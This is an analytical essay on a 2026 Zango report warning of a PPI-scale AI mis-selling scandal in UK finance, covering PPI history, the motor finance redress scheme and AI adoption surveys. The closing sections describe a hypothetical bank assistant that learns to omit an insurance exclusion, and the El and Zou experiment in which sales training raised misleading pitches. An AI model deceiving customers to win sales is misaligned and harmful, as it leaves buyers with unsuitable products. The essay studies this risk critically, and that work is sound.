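# The Zango report's warning of a PPI-scale AI scandal in UK finance

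## The Zango report and its "two weeks" warning

In late April 2026, Zango, a London company that sells AI software for regulatory compliance, published *The Future of AI Governance & Compliance in Financial Services*, a study of how financial firms in the UK and Europe control the AI they use. One contributor, an unnamed head of compliance at a British wealth manager, warned that a scandal like the one over payment protection insurance "could happen in two weeks with AI". A newspaper put the remark in its headline.

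Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered the repayments on a loan or card if the borrower lost income. British lenders sold it for over two decades, including to millions of people whom it did not suit, and later paid more than £38 billion in compensation. In UK finance, "PPI" now stands for mis-selling (selling products that are misdescribed or unsuitable for the customer) on a national scale. So the compliance head made a claim about size as well as speed. Someone could believe that AI will soon harm some bank customers without expecting the harm to reach the scale of PPI.

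### Regulators and terms

Two authorities carry out most regulation of UK retail finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms behave in markets and treat their customers, which includes mis-selling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, including whether they could survive heavy losses. A redress bill in the billions would concern both regulators. The House of Commons Treasury Committee scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA.

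Long before the present wave of AI, banks used statistical models to score loan applicants or flag unusual card payments. These older models normally give the same score whenever they get the same inputs, and their owners can test them on thousands of past cases before using them with customers. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, is less predictable because its output varies with context. Two customers who ask a chatbot the same question in different words may get different advice. Agentic AI uses other software to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, with limited human direction. An agent working on complaints might read the file, look up the policy terms, calculate an offer and send it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* also includes learning from feedback and adapting to a changing environment in its definition of agentic AI.

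Zango based its argument on the move from the older models to these newer systems. A firm cannot list every context in which it will use a generative or agentic system, so it cannot fully validate the outputs in advance, and a single thorough test before launch becomes a much less useful control. In the trade press article *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn* (Whalen, 2026), Dean Nash, a senior legal executive at the banking group Santander and an adviser to Zango, said that the new systems make judgements and "cannot be fully tested in advance". A traditional credit model also meets cases that its builders never tried, so the difference is one of degree, but it matters when the input can be anything a customer might type.

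### How Zango gathered its material

Zango announced the study in early 2026, in the same notice that introduced Nash as a new advisory board member. According to FF News' *New Cross-industry Research on the Future of AI Governance in Financial Services* (2026), Nash's role would include shaping the research, and senior people from financial institutions would work with independent research partners "affiliated with" the universities of Oxford and Glasgow.

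The press release that followed in April, which supplied the text of Financial IT's *UK Finance Firms Warn of No Shared AI Governance Standard* (2026), outlines the method. Zango interviewed 27 "C-suite and senior leaders" in risk, compliance and AI governance at UK and European institutions. Another 60 practitioners took part in four industry roundtables. Zango named ten firms whose senior people contributed: the banks Santander, Standard Chartered, Lloyds Banking Group, Commerzbank, Allica Bank and Monzo, the app-based finance company Revolut, the payment companies Stripe and Ecommpay, and the wealth manager St James's Place. These firms may not account for all 87 people, and the coverage does not link the PPI remark to any particular one of them.

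John Glen MP, a member of the Treasury Committee, is listed as a contributor to the report, though his participation does not bind the committee. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' science and technology spokesperson in the House of Lords and co-chair of Parliament's cross-party group on AI, wrote the foreword. He complained that firms still lack a translation of the regulators' high-level principles into daily practice, and he urged the industry not to wait for "the first major AI-fuelled financial scandal" to act.

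The contributors described a governance gap between the AI a firm has deployed and the AI it can identify, test, monitor and answer for. Business and technology teams bring in AI much faster than risk and compliance staff can oversee it. Several institutions could not identify all the AI tools they were using. Leaders also said that UK firms lack operational guidance like that published by a Treasury-led partnership in the United States in February 2026 and by the Monetary Authority of Singapore in March. Without it, they said, each firm works out the same problems alone, and controls differ between firms. Zango proposes that practitioners write guidance for their own sector and involve regulators in the drafting, following the precedent of the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body whose guidance the government endorses.

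### From one remark to a headline

None of that material mentions PPI, including the press release as Financial IT ran it and Whalen's article. The public knows the passage only through one City AM article, *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in ‘two weeks’*. To weigh the warning, a reader has to separate several statements that appear close together in that article but make rather different claims.

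According to the newspaper, several leaders brought up PPI as a "mis-selling problem that built up over years", which hardly anyone would dispute. Zango itself then added that "AI significantly compresses that timeline." That sentence gives no figure, so it would be true whether AI cut the build-up of a mis-selling problem from twenty years to five or to six months.

The two-week estimate came from the compliance head, whom City AM identified only as a compliance boss at a "major UK wealth manager". The article quoted the words "could happen in two weeks with AI", but the subject of that sentence, "PPI", was City AM's paraphrase. The headline made AI the trigger of a "PPI level scandal", and the opening line attributed the two weeks to "a fresh report", so one person's estimate appeared to be the finding of a study with 87 participants. Judging by the quoted passage, Zango itself claimed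 only that things would go faster.

The remark is also vague about what would take two weeks. The speaker may have meant that an AI system could mis-sell products in that time, with discovery, complaints and compensation following over years, or that customers' losses could reach billions within the two weeks. The speaker may also have meant only that software works faster than a sales force, without having any sum in mind. City AM gives no product, number of customers or loss per customer that would settle the matter. The claim that an AI system could make many bad decisions in two weeks is much easier to defend than the claim that it could create a £38 billion liability in that time.

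The mechanism Zango proposed is more informative than the "two weeks" remark. It described a "mismatch" in which AI produces unintended outcomes that traditional compliance monitoring, a firm's routine checks that its conduct meets the rules, does not pick up. These checks include reviews of customer files and analysis of complaints. Zango wrote that such errors could "compound significantly before anything visibly goes wrong". On this account, what matters is how long an error goes undetected. A bank that notices a faulty system on its second day has two days' worth of customers to put right, however fast the system runs, but even a slow system can do great damage if nobody notices for a year. For the "two weeks" warning to hold, AI would have to cause harm quickly and checks would have to miss it, and the remark itself supports neither assumption.

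### How much the interviews can carry

Several people who run compliance concede that their firms cannot list their own AI tools. The admission is credible because they know their firms directly and it does them no credit. The evidence would be stronger if Zango's published summary gave a count, because "several" of 27 interviewees could mean a minority problem or a common one. The seriousness also depends on which tools are missing, since an unlisted note-taking app matters less than an unlisted system that advises customers.

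The compliance head's forecast does not have that standing, because it concerned an event that had not happened, and seniority in a wealth manager is no special qualification for estimating how quickly losses would mount across an industry. Interviews can establish that executives fear a harm, but measuring how often it occurs would require error rates from systems in live use, complaints that investigators have traced to an AI decision, or records of redress that firms have already paid for one. Zango's summary includes none of these. Several leaders' use of the PPI comparison does not make it better founded, since PPI is the scandal that anyone in British compliance would think of first.

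The choice of interviewees also tilts the report toward concern. Zango interviewed people in risk, compliance and AI governance. That is sensible for a study of how firms govern AI, but their job is to look for what might go wrong, and some of them told Zango that colleagues in other departments were moving too fast for them to keep up. The published description of the interviewees does not include those colleagues, who might have confirmed everything or described tests, launch limits or human sign-off that the compliance department never sees. Executives who agree to an hour-long interview about AI governance probably also worry about it more than those who decline.

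A serving head of compliance could hardly say on the record that the industry might be two weeks from another PPI scandal, so a promise of anonymity may have produced a franker answer than any regulator would get. But anonymity also means nobody can ask the speaker what the two weeks were meant to measure, or check whether the speaker's own firm runs the kind of system the remark assumes.

Despite these reservations, the quality of the contributors gives the report some credibility. Executives at Lloyds, Standard Chartered and Santander are close to the decisions in question, and firms of that size do not attach their names to a start-up's research without some thought. Shadow AI Watch, a small site that follows unsanctioned AI use in companies, warned its readers about Zango's commercial motive but judged that the contributor list and structured interviews made the study more credible than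 the usual vendor survey. That seems fair for the report's account of governance inside firms, but it adds little support to the two-week estimate, because a firm that contributes to a study does not necessarily endorse every remark another contributor makes.

The reported involvement of partners affiliated with Oxford and Glasgow adds very little to the evidence, because neither the announcement in FF News nor the April coverage names them or describes what they did. "Affiliated with" a university can describe anyone from a professor to a visiting fellow. Zango sells to the market it studied, and an outside researcher could have provided a check by designing the questions, coding the transcripts or reviewing the draft independently.

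The volume of press coverage doesn't add support for the claims either, because the articles repeat claims from a single source. Most followed the press release closely, and FinTech Global's *Senior leaders warn of critical AI compliance shortfall* cites another news site, Financial Reporter, for the context of the findings. Salivio's (2026) *UK financial firms lack shared AI governance standard* does add a statement from Willem Wellinghoff, the chief compliance officer of Ecommpay.

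### The interests behind the study

Ritesh Singhania and Shashank Agarwal founded Zango in 2024. When it announced a $4.8 million funding round, Zango said that its AI agents follow changes in regulation, find gaps in a firm's compliance and keep the firm ready for an audit, and that its software also tests controls. By 2026 it was calling itself "the AI compliance layer for financial services". A company in this business gains when compliance departments feel they are falling behind. Zango would probably also gain from a new industry standard, because its customers would need to compare their policies and controls with one more set of requirements, which is the service it sells.

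Zango's own agents also rely on large language models, which its study describes as impossible to validate fully in advance. In the funding announcement, Singhania said that Zango pairs its agents with human reviewers "to ensure 100% accuracy". Human review of each output is a reasonable response to the limits of advance testing, but a guarantee of perfect accuracy conflicts with the study's own reasoning.

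At least three of the ten named firms have some tie to the company:

- Santander employs Dean Nash, who sits on Zango's advisory board and had a part in shaping the research to which Santander's people contributed.
- Allica Bank's chief executive, Richard Davies, put money into Zango's funding round.
- Monzo may be a customer. FinTech Global's *Zango AI raises $4.8m to advance compliance tools* (2025) listed it among the firms already using Zango's agents, whereas Zango itself claimed only to be "gaining traction" with Monzo, a phrase that could cover a trial or a sales conversation.

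Contributors with no tie to Zango also have preferences about who writes the rules. Wellinghoff told Salivio that if the industry waits for governments and regulators to legislate, it risks "static frameworks" that cannot keep pace with the technology, and that firms must be "the architects of our own compliance". Many regulated companies would rather write the detailed rules themselves than have someone else write them. This is not an argument against industry guidance, which can draw on knowledge that regulators lack. But agreement among firms that an industry standard is needed is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no stake in who writes it.

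These interests are most likely to have influenced the proposed remedy, which suits both the publisher and the contributors. They are much less likely to have influenced an admission that a firm has lost track of its AI tools, which suits nobody at the firm. The complaint about missing guidance also has some support from outside Zango's circle. In a separate industry survey, *AI governance*, 41% said that AI governance lacks practical implementation guidance. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) still described "shifting and uncertain regulatory expectations", though a law firm also has an interest in selling advice about that uncertainty.

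### Fraud, cyber attack and the Mythos model

Most people who read about the study in April will have read about crime. Financial IT's text moves directly from the governance gap to the claim that criminal organisations are "already exploiting that gap". As proof, it cites global fraud losses of $579 billion in 2025 and the 90% of financial professionals who report more AI-enabled attacks. Fraud is different from mis-selling, in which a firm wrongs its own customers, usually without any outsider's help, and owes them redress. In fraud, a criminal deceives the customer or the firm, and the answer to who bears the loss is different.

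Shadow AI Watch observed that Zango's study doesn't name a primary source for the $579 billion. Both numbers match Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report*, published in March 2026. Its total of $579.4 billion consists of $517.4 billion in bank fraud and $62 billion in scams on consumers and businesses. The total covers fraud of every kind, with or without AI, and includes about $38.6 billion of cheque fraud, based on adding up the regional figures.

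The total is also an estimate from a model. The research firm Celent started with more than 500 published estimates and reports of financial crime, extrapolated to countries without figures, compared the result with worldwide totals from international bodies, and adjusted it using economic data and crime indices. Where a worldwide total came from an earlier year, Celent raised it to 2025 levels to allow for economic growth and technology that helps criminals. Some of the reported growth may therefore reflect an assumption about technology rather than a measurement. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* cites an INTERPOL figure of $442 billion for global losses in the same year, $137 billion less than Celent's total.

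Nobody has worked out how much of this involves AI. Colin Parsons, who heads fraud product strategy at Nasdaq Verafin, told a Payments Dive event that he and his colleagues see AI in everything that day-to-day fraudsters do, but that it is "hard to put a number on it". At a growth rate of 9.2% a year, the 2023 total must have been about $486 billion, so losses rose by some $93 billion in two years. Even if AI caused the entire increase, that would be about a sixth of the figure in Zango's press release.

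The 90% figure comes from a survey of 505 anti-financial-crime specialists at institutions with assets of $10 billion or more. It is the share who had noticed an increase in AI-driven attacks at their own institutions over two years (Nasdaq Verafin, 2026). The figure reflects respondents' impressions, doesn't measure the size of the increase, and comes from a company that sells fraud-detection software to more than 2,750 financial institutions. Even if all the attacks were real, they would not show that criminals exploit the gap Zango describes, because a fraudster can clone a relative's voice to empty someone's account whether or not the bank keeps track of its own chatbots.

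Anthropic's Mythos model dominated the coverage because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own, Anthropic had restricted its release for that reason, and the Bank of England was preparing to convene the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre about it in the same week. Zango's press release linked the study to that meeting, and editors followed its lead. Sims's *UK finance firms issue warning over cyber threat* presented the findings as a security issue and did not mention mis-selling.

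Fraud and hacking could hurt very many bank customers in two weeks, perhaps more easily than bad advice could. But they would do so in a different way, so evidence about them is not evidence about firms' own conduct. The rest of the argument concerns the harm the compliance head had in mind, in which a firm's AI treats the firm's customers wrongly.

### The warning as six premises

Nobody in the published material sets the warning out as an argument, so the premises below come from several speakers. The forecast of a scandal requires all of the first four to be true. The proposal for a standard requires less, because a slower scandal, or one a tenth the size of PPI, would still be worth preventing. A reader can therefore reject the two-week claim and still support the standard, provided it would work.

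1. **AI shapes decisions about many customers.** The systems have to recommend products, set prices, refuse applications, settle claims or do something of similar consequence. A firm can use AI widely for drafting emails and summarising meetings without exposing its customers to much.
2. **It can err in ways that firms have not tested beforehand.** This is Nash's point about systems whose output depends on context.
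3. **Firms' checks miss the errors.** Zango's "mismatch" belongs here. Without it the harm may start quickly but will also stop quickly.
4. **Losses could reach PPI-scale in weeks.** PPI-scale means comparable to PPI both in total redress, at about £38 billion, and in the number of customers, in the millions, across many firms. Only the compliance head put a time on this.
5. **Present rules do not show firms how to prevent it.** Clement-Jones made this complaint in the foreword, and City AM set beside the study the Treasury Committee's criticism that institutions were doing too little about the risks of AI. The FCA's position, in the same article, is that the existing regime has enough "regulatory bite" to make new rules for AI unnecessary.
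6. **A shared implementation standard would.** Such a standard is detailed guidance that turns general rules into controls a firm can put in place and a supervisor can check. Singhania named it as the thing that is missing.

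## The PPI scandal and what "PPI-scale" means

Several of the leaders Zango interviewed remembered PPI as a problem that built up over years. If it took that long because nobody could see the harm, faster software and weak checks might repeat the scandal in less time. But if lenders and regulators could see the harm and let it continue, the delay came from their decisions, which AI would not necessarily speed up.

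### How a sale worked

PPI was add-on insurance that salespeople at banks and car dealers offered while customers were arranging credit. By then customers had chosen a lender, and they rarely looked elsewhere for cover. The Competition Commission, the public body that then investigated uncompetitive markets, called this a "point-of-sale advantage" in its *PPI — Final Report* (2009) and concluded that it let lenders charge persistently high prices. Some borrowers also had the impression that taking the insurance would improve their chances of getting the loan, according to an official inquiry that The Independent covered.

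A policy usually paid the loan instalments for up to a year if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. But its exclusions prevented many buyers from claiming, including some who were self-employed or already had a medical condition. *Protection racket* (Tutton and Hopwood Road, 2005) studied 564 cases from the local offices of Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. In one case, a bank lent £14,500 to a widow in Lincolnshire who was living on state benefits, and insisted that she take PPI, although nobody in her position could claim on it. The premium raised her debt to £16,500, and the repayments left her £160 a month to live on.

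The most expensive form of PPI was the single-premium policy. The lender charged the premium for the whole term upfront, added it to the loan and charged interest on it. According to the FCA, single-premium policies on unsecured loans made up about 48% of all PPI sold, and credit card cover made up about 36%.

Another borrower, in Cornwall, took a secured loan of £17,800 and did not realise that PPI had raised it to £22,962. The premium was £5,162, or 29% of the amount she wanted to borrow. The case record does not include an interest rate or term, so the figures below assume 9% a year, charged monthly, over ten years.

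| | Loan alone | Loan with PPI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | £17,800 | £22,962 | £5,162 |
| Monthly repayment | £225 | £291 | £65 |
| Total repaid | £27,058 | £34,905 | £7,847 |

On these assumptions, the insurance cost £7,847, including £2,685 in interest on the premium. If the borrower had lost her job and the insurer had paid every instalment for a year, she would have received about £3,490, less than half the cost of the policy. A borrower ruled out by the exclusions would have paid the same £7,847 and received no payout.

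Card policies looked cheaper because lenders quoted them as a monthly charge, typically 79p for every £100 owed. That comes to about £95 a year on a steady balance of £1,000. Some policies paid so little that a borrower who claimed for a full year might reduce the debt by only £12.

Insurers paid out only 14% of PPI premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance, according to a Competition Commission finding that The Independent reported in 2008. Much of the rest went to the lender as commission, usually without the customer's knowledge.

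### From the first warning to the claims deadline

Citizens Advice published evidence of PPI mis-selling in 1995, according to its *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal*. In September 2005, it made a "super-complaint" to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's consumer and competition regulator. The OFT had 90 days to reply to super-complaints. Shortly before the deadline, it announced a market study, according to CMS Law-Now's *OFT announces market study into payment protection insurance* (2005). In February 2007, it referred the market to the Competition Commission for a full investigation.

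In January 2009 the Commission announced its decision to ban single premiums and to stop lenders selling PPI within seven days of selling the credit. Barclays appealed, and a tribunal ruled that the Commission had not weighed the inconvenience to customers of waiting seven days, but did not overturn the finding that competition had failed. The Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) describes another year of surveys and modelling, after which the Commission chose the same package for the main types of PPI. Most of the new rules took effect in October 2011, six years after the super-complaint.

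A different regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), handled compensation for past sales until the FCA replaced it in 2013. In August 2010 the FSA issued rules on how firms should judge PPI complaints and compensate customers. The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to strike down the rules, arguing that firms that had followed the detailed sales rules could not owe compensation under the regulator's broad principles, such as the duty to treat customers fairly. Banks put complaints on hold during the case. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2011, and the banks did not appeal.

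The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* shows how much that judgment affected payments. Firms paid £28.6 million in April 2011 and £535.5 million in December, almost nineteen times as much. Payments peaked at £735.3 million in May 2012. They rose because lenders had lost a legal argument about whether they had to pay compensation, not because lenders had learned anything new about what they had sold.

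A second wave of claims followed a Supreme Court ruling in November 2014. Susan Plevin's lender had not told her that commission made up more than 71% of the price of her PPI, and the court held that this failure made their relationship unfair. Customers could now complain even if the policy had suited them. The FCA's rules required firms to repay the part of the commission above 50% of the premium, according to Motor Finance Online. On the Cornish borrower's premium of £5,162, a 71% commission would have meant a refund of about £1,080 before interest, far less than a full refund for mis-selling.

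The FCA also set a complaints deadline of 29 August 2019 and advertised it for two years. Customers made 1.4 million complaints in the final month.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First published warning to super-complaint | 1995 to September 2005 | About 10 years |
| Super-complaint to full investigation | September 2005 to February 2007 | 17 months |
| Competition Commission's investigation | February 2007 to January 2009 | Almost 2 years |
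| Barclays' appeal and the Commission's second report | January 2009 to October 2010 | Almost 21 months |
| FSA complaint rules to High Court judgment | August 2010 to April 2011 | 8 months |
| High Court judgment to claims deadline | April 2011 to August 2019 | 8 years 4 months |
| Plevin ruling to FCA rules taking effect (overlaps the row above) | November 2014 to August 2017 | 33 months |

### What the £38 billion covers

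Firms reported paying £38.3 billion between January 2011 and December 2019, which is the total usually quoted. By 2015 the figures came from 23 firms, which received 95% of PPI complaints. The total excludes payments by smaller firms, payments made before 2011 or after 2019, and the cost of handling complaints. Firms were still paying £332.4 million a month at the end of that period, so the final sum must be higher.

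The number of customers is less certain. The FCA counted 32.4 million complaints, but a person with three loans could complain three times, and some people who complained had never had a policy. Firms paid redress (compensation meant to put customers in the position they should have been in) in over 80% of complaints where a policy existed. Industry estimates from 2005 put the number of policies in force at around 20 million, with another 6.5 to 7.5 million sold each year.

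Dividing the money by the 32.4 million complaints gives about £1,180 each. Successful customers received more than that on average, because the total includes complaints that failed. Legal Futures' *Citizens Advice trains guns on CMCs* gave an average of £3,100 for claims in the earlier years, when single-premium policies made up more of the work. Later payments for undisclosed commission were smaller.

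The FCA's totals do not separate refunded premiums from interest, but the usual formula for a single-premium policy shows the rough proportions. The firm returned the premium and the loan interest charged on it, then added simple interest at 8% a year for the time the customer had been without the money. If the Cornish borrower had won her complaint on the day her ten-year loan ended, she would have received £5,162 in premium, £2,685 in loan interest and about £3,110 in simple interest. Interest would have made up more than half of the total of roughly £10,960.

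Part of the £38 billion was interest that built up before customers were compensated. If firms found and settled a scandal within weeks, hardly any interest would build up, so the original losses would have to be much larger than PPI's to reach the same total.

### Did lenders know?

PPI was very profitable. The Competition Commission estimated that the 12 largest sellers made £1.4 billion more than their cost of capital in 2006, with a return on equity of 490%, according to Retail Banker International. Credit Suisse analysts estimated that PPI supplied more than 10% of gross profits at Barclays, Lloyds TSB, Alliance & Leicester and Northern Rock, according to The Independent's *OFT starts payment protection inquiry*. Many lenders made little or nothing on the loans themselves, so a bank that gave up PPI while its competitors kept selling it would have had to raise its loan rates and would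 have lost borrowers to them. Sales staff on commission, like their employers, had little reason to check whether a customer could ever claim.

The penalties were tiny compared with the profits. The FSA had fined 12 institutions by mid-2008, and Life Insurance International listed a £1.085 million fine on HFC, part of HSBC, among the notable ones. In 2006, the 12 largest sellers together made that much excess profit about every seven hours.

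Firms should have suspected from the ombudsman's rulings that they were deciding PPI complaints wrongly. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between firms and their customers, found for the customer in 89% of cases in 2009, according to its *Impact of PPI mis selling report*. In late 2011 it was still overturning 88% of the rejections it saw. Firms later agreed to look again at more than 2.5 million complaints from 2012 and 2013 that they might have wrongly rejected or underpaid.

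Lenders did have a case. The industry said that insurers approved about 85% of claims, and Citizens Advice saw mainly people who were already in financial trouble. A high price is not in itself mis-selling, and head office could not hear what a salesperson told each borrower. The law firm CMS's 2005 note, *Criticism of the payment protection insurance market*, pointed out that much of the evidence from Citizens Advice predated the FSA's regulation of PPI sales.

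But the same note warned that if the charity was right, the FSA's fairness principles could lead to "retrospective action against much of the market". Lawyers described the industry's eventual liability five years before the FSA wrote its complaint rules. Insurers also knew from their own accounts how little of the premium they paid out. Lenders knew enough in 2005 to investigate, although they could not have known that the bill would reach £38 billion.

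Lenders kept selling PPI after the super-complaint. Life Insurance International reported that five big banks stopped offering single-premium policies only at the end of January 2009, more than three years later. Even if sales of all types of PPI had fallen to half their 2005 rate, lenders would have sold another 11 million or so policies in that time.

This makes PPI an awkward precedent for Zango's argument about errors that checks miss. Many people noticed the problem with PPI, but sales continued because they were profitable. Better monitoring would have given managers more evidence when they already had plenty. An AI system that earned a bank large profits by recommending poor products might stay in use for the same reason, even if monitoring worked perfectly. If an error earned the bank nothing, managers would have good reason to fix it once they found it.

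### Measuring "PPI-scale" against motor finance

Whether a scandal is PPI-scale depends on total redress as well as on the number of customers and firms. A scandal can affect millions of people and still fall far short of PPI if the average payment is small. The largest recent case for comparison is the car loan scandal, which newspapers often put at £9 billion and which is covered by an FCA compensation scheme.

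Most car buyers who borrow do so through the dealer, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. The FCA banned these arrangements in January 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court found that one borrower, Marcus Johnson, had an unfair relationship with his lender. In March 2026 the FCA set up a scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. It covers customers whose lenders did not tell them about a discretionary arrangement, an unusually high commission or an exclusive tie between lender and dealer.

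Most customers would receive the average of the commission on their loan and the FCA's estimate of their loss, plus interest. FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) estimates that firms would pay £7.5 billion in redress and £1.6 billion to run the scheme, which gives the £9.1 billion in the headlines. PPI's £38.3 billion excludes running costs, so the fair comparison is with the £7.5 billion.

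| Measure | PPI | Motor finance scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 32.4 million complaints | 12.1 million eligible loans |
| Redress per case | About £1,180 per complaint; £3,100 per claim in the earlier years | £829 on average; half would receive £661 or less |
| Firms | 12 lenders made about 85% of sales | 34 lenders made about 89% of loans |
| Total redress | £38.3 billion paid by the end of 2019 | £7.5 billion expected |

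Motor finance easily meets the tests for customers and firms. It involves more lenders than the table suggests. *City watchdog scolds motor finance lenders over redress scheme* (Norman, 2026) reports that the FCA wrote to over 100 of them in June 2026 about their preparations. But the expected redress is only a fifth of PPI's. The FCA assumes that three-quarters of eligible customers will take part. If all of them did, the sum would rise to £10 billion, still little more than a quarter of PPI's. Adjusting for inflation would widen the gap, since firms paid most of the PPI money over a decade ago.

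No customer has received money under the scheme so far. Three lenders and the consumer group Consumer Voice challenged it, and in July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended the duty to calculate and pay redress. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it worked out the compensation formula, and it asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement*). The correction would change the average payment by less than £10, or at most about £120 million across all eligible loans.

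If the challengers lose and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to start in 2027, six years after it banned discretionary commission. Delay adds to the redress bill here too, by about £320 million in the FCA's model if the assumed payment date moves from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 and every eligible customer takes part.

If the scheme fails, lenders may have to settle complaints one at a time. The FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* says a revised scheme could delay compensation until 2028 or later. The FCA estimates that handling complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion extra. That would bring the total bill to more than £15 billion, roughly half of it for administration.

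The small average payment explains most of the gap with PPI. At £829 a loan, lenders would have to compensate borrowers on about 46 million loans to reach PPI's £38.3 billion. The FCA counted only about 31 million over more than seventeen years of lending. If all of them had qualified for the average payment, redress would have come to about £26 billion.

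## How AI could treat many customers wrongly at once

Banks needed thousands of salespeople to sell PPI to millions of borrowers, one conversation at a time. A single AI system can hold all of those conversations, so one fault in it can affect everyone who uses it. The number of people affected would depend on which jobs firms give to AI.

### Where firms use AI

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that the survey's respondents and scope had changed.

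Other surveys give much lower figures. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 that found only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely to use it as small ones. Since large firms serve most bank customers, the regulators' figure is probably the better guide to how many people AI could affect.

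An adoption rate doesn't distinguish between a bank that uses AI to summarise meetings and one that uses it to decide who gets a mortgage. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, breaks adoption down by use. In its survey of 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, four of the five most common uses were in the back office.

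| Use of AI | Share of firms at pilot stage or beyond |
|---|---|
| Automating internal processes | 79% |
| Software development | 75% |
| Managing data and knowledge | 69% |
| Customer support | 74% |
| Sales and outreach | 67% |
| Marketing and personalisation | 64% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 54% |
| Professional financial advice | 34% of fintechs, 37% of traditional institutions |

These percentages include pilots, which may involve only a few customers. More than half of the firms are based in emerging and developing economies, and over a third have 50 employees or fewer, so the table is at best a rough guide to what British high-street banks do.

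The UK survey is more informative about AI agents. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire answered detailed questions about them.

| AI agents in UK financial firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Use agents that can act within set rules | 46% |
| Use agents that need human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Use agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use agents for automated customer communications | 16%, or 34% including plans |
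| Use or plan to use agents to approve customer outcomes | At most 9% |

Few UK firms let an agent decide what happens to a customer, and few expect to within a year. But the agent figures leave out older credit-scoring models, and a faulty scoring model can affect as many people as a faulty chatbot. They also leave out AI's influence on staff, such as when a call handler reads a customer a wrong answer that an AI tool suggested.

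Firms have also clearly moved towards AI systems whose answers they cannot list and check in advance. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Two years later, generative AI, a slightly different category, accounted for 56% of reported systems.

### A system that learns to sell

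Suppose a bank's online assistant offers income protection insurance to people who are taking out a loan, and the policy excludes the self-employed. The bank wants more sales, so its developers use customers' responses to improve the assistant:

1. The assistant words the offer in many ways, and some versions mention the exclusion.
2. Customers who hear about the exclusion buy less often.
3. The developers train the model on conversations that ended in a sale.
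4. Few of those conversations mention the exclusion, so the model learns to leave it out.

Nobody at the bank has decided to mislead anyone. The bank could get the same result without training the assistant, by running two versions and keeping the one that sold more.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for sales makes language models less honest. Two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, wrote sales pitches from real Amazon descriptions of electronic goods. For each product, 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between two pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons. A separate model then checked pitches for 1,024 new products against the product descriptions and flagged any misrepresentation.

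| Model and training | Pitches that misrepresented the product | Contests won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 2.28% | |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 2.41% | 56.3% |
| Llama, trained on pitches and reasons | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.91% | |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 1.43% | 50.1% |
| Qwen, trained on pitches and reasons | 1.27% | 50.5% |

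The paper's best-known result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products in 2.41% of pitches, up from 2.28%, a rise of only 5.7%. The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 test products, assuming one pitch per product. Qwen's rate rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved, so the extra misrepresentation can't have been a trade-off for higher sales.

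The misrepresentation rate before training may matter more to a bank than the increase from training. The untrained Llama misrepresented about one product in 44, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. At that rate, a million sales conversations would include 22,800 misleading pitches. The largest increase from training, Qwen's from 0.91% to 1.43%, would add about 5,200.

Neither number applies directly to a supervised bank. The models were far weaker than those a bank can buy in late 2026, the products were things like phone cases, and no compliance officer reviewed the wording. A bank can also restrict its assistant to approved product descriptions or make it show every buyer the same list of exclusions.

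In one respect, though, the experiment was too lenient for insurance. In El and Zou's example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material, and the trained model described it as silicone, which the product description did not support. They treated the omission as acceptable, but failing to mention an exclusion is a serious fault in an insurance sale, and the test was not designed to catch it. Insurance customers may also learn about an exclusion only when a claim fails, whereas they could feel what a watch case is made of when it arrives.

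An AI system that sells the wrong product does more damage if it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Ordinary people shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, shifted them by 8.3 points. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

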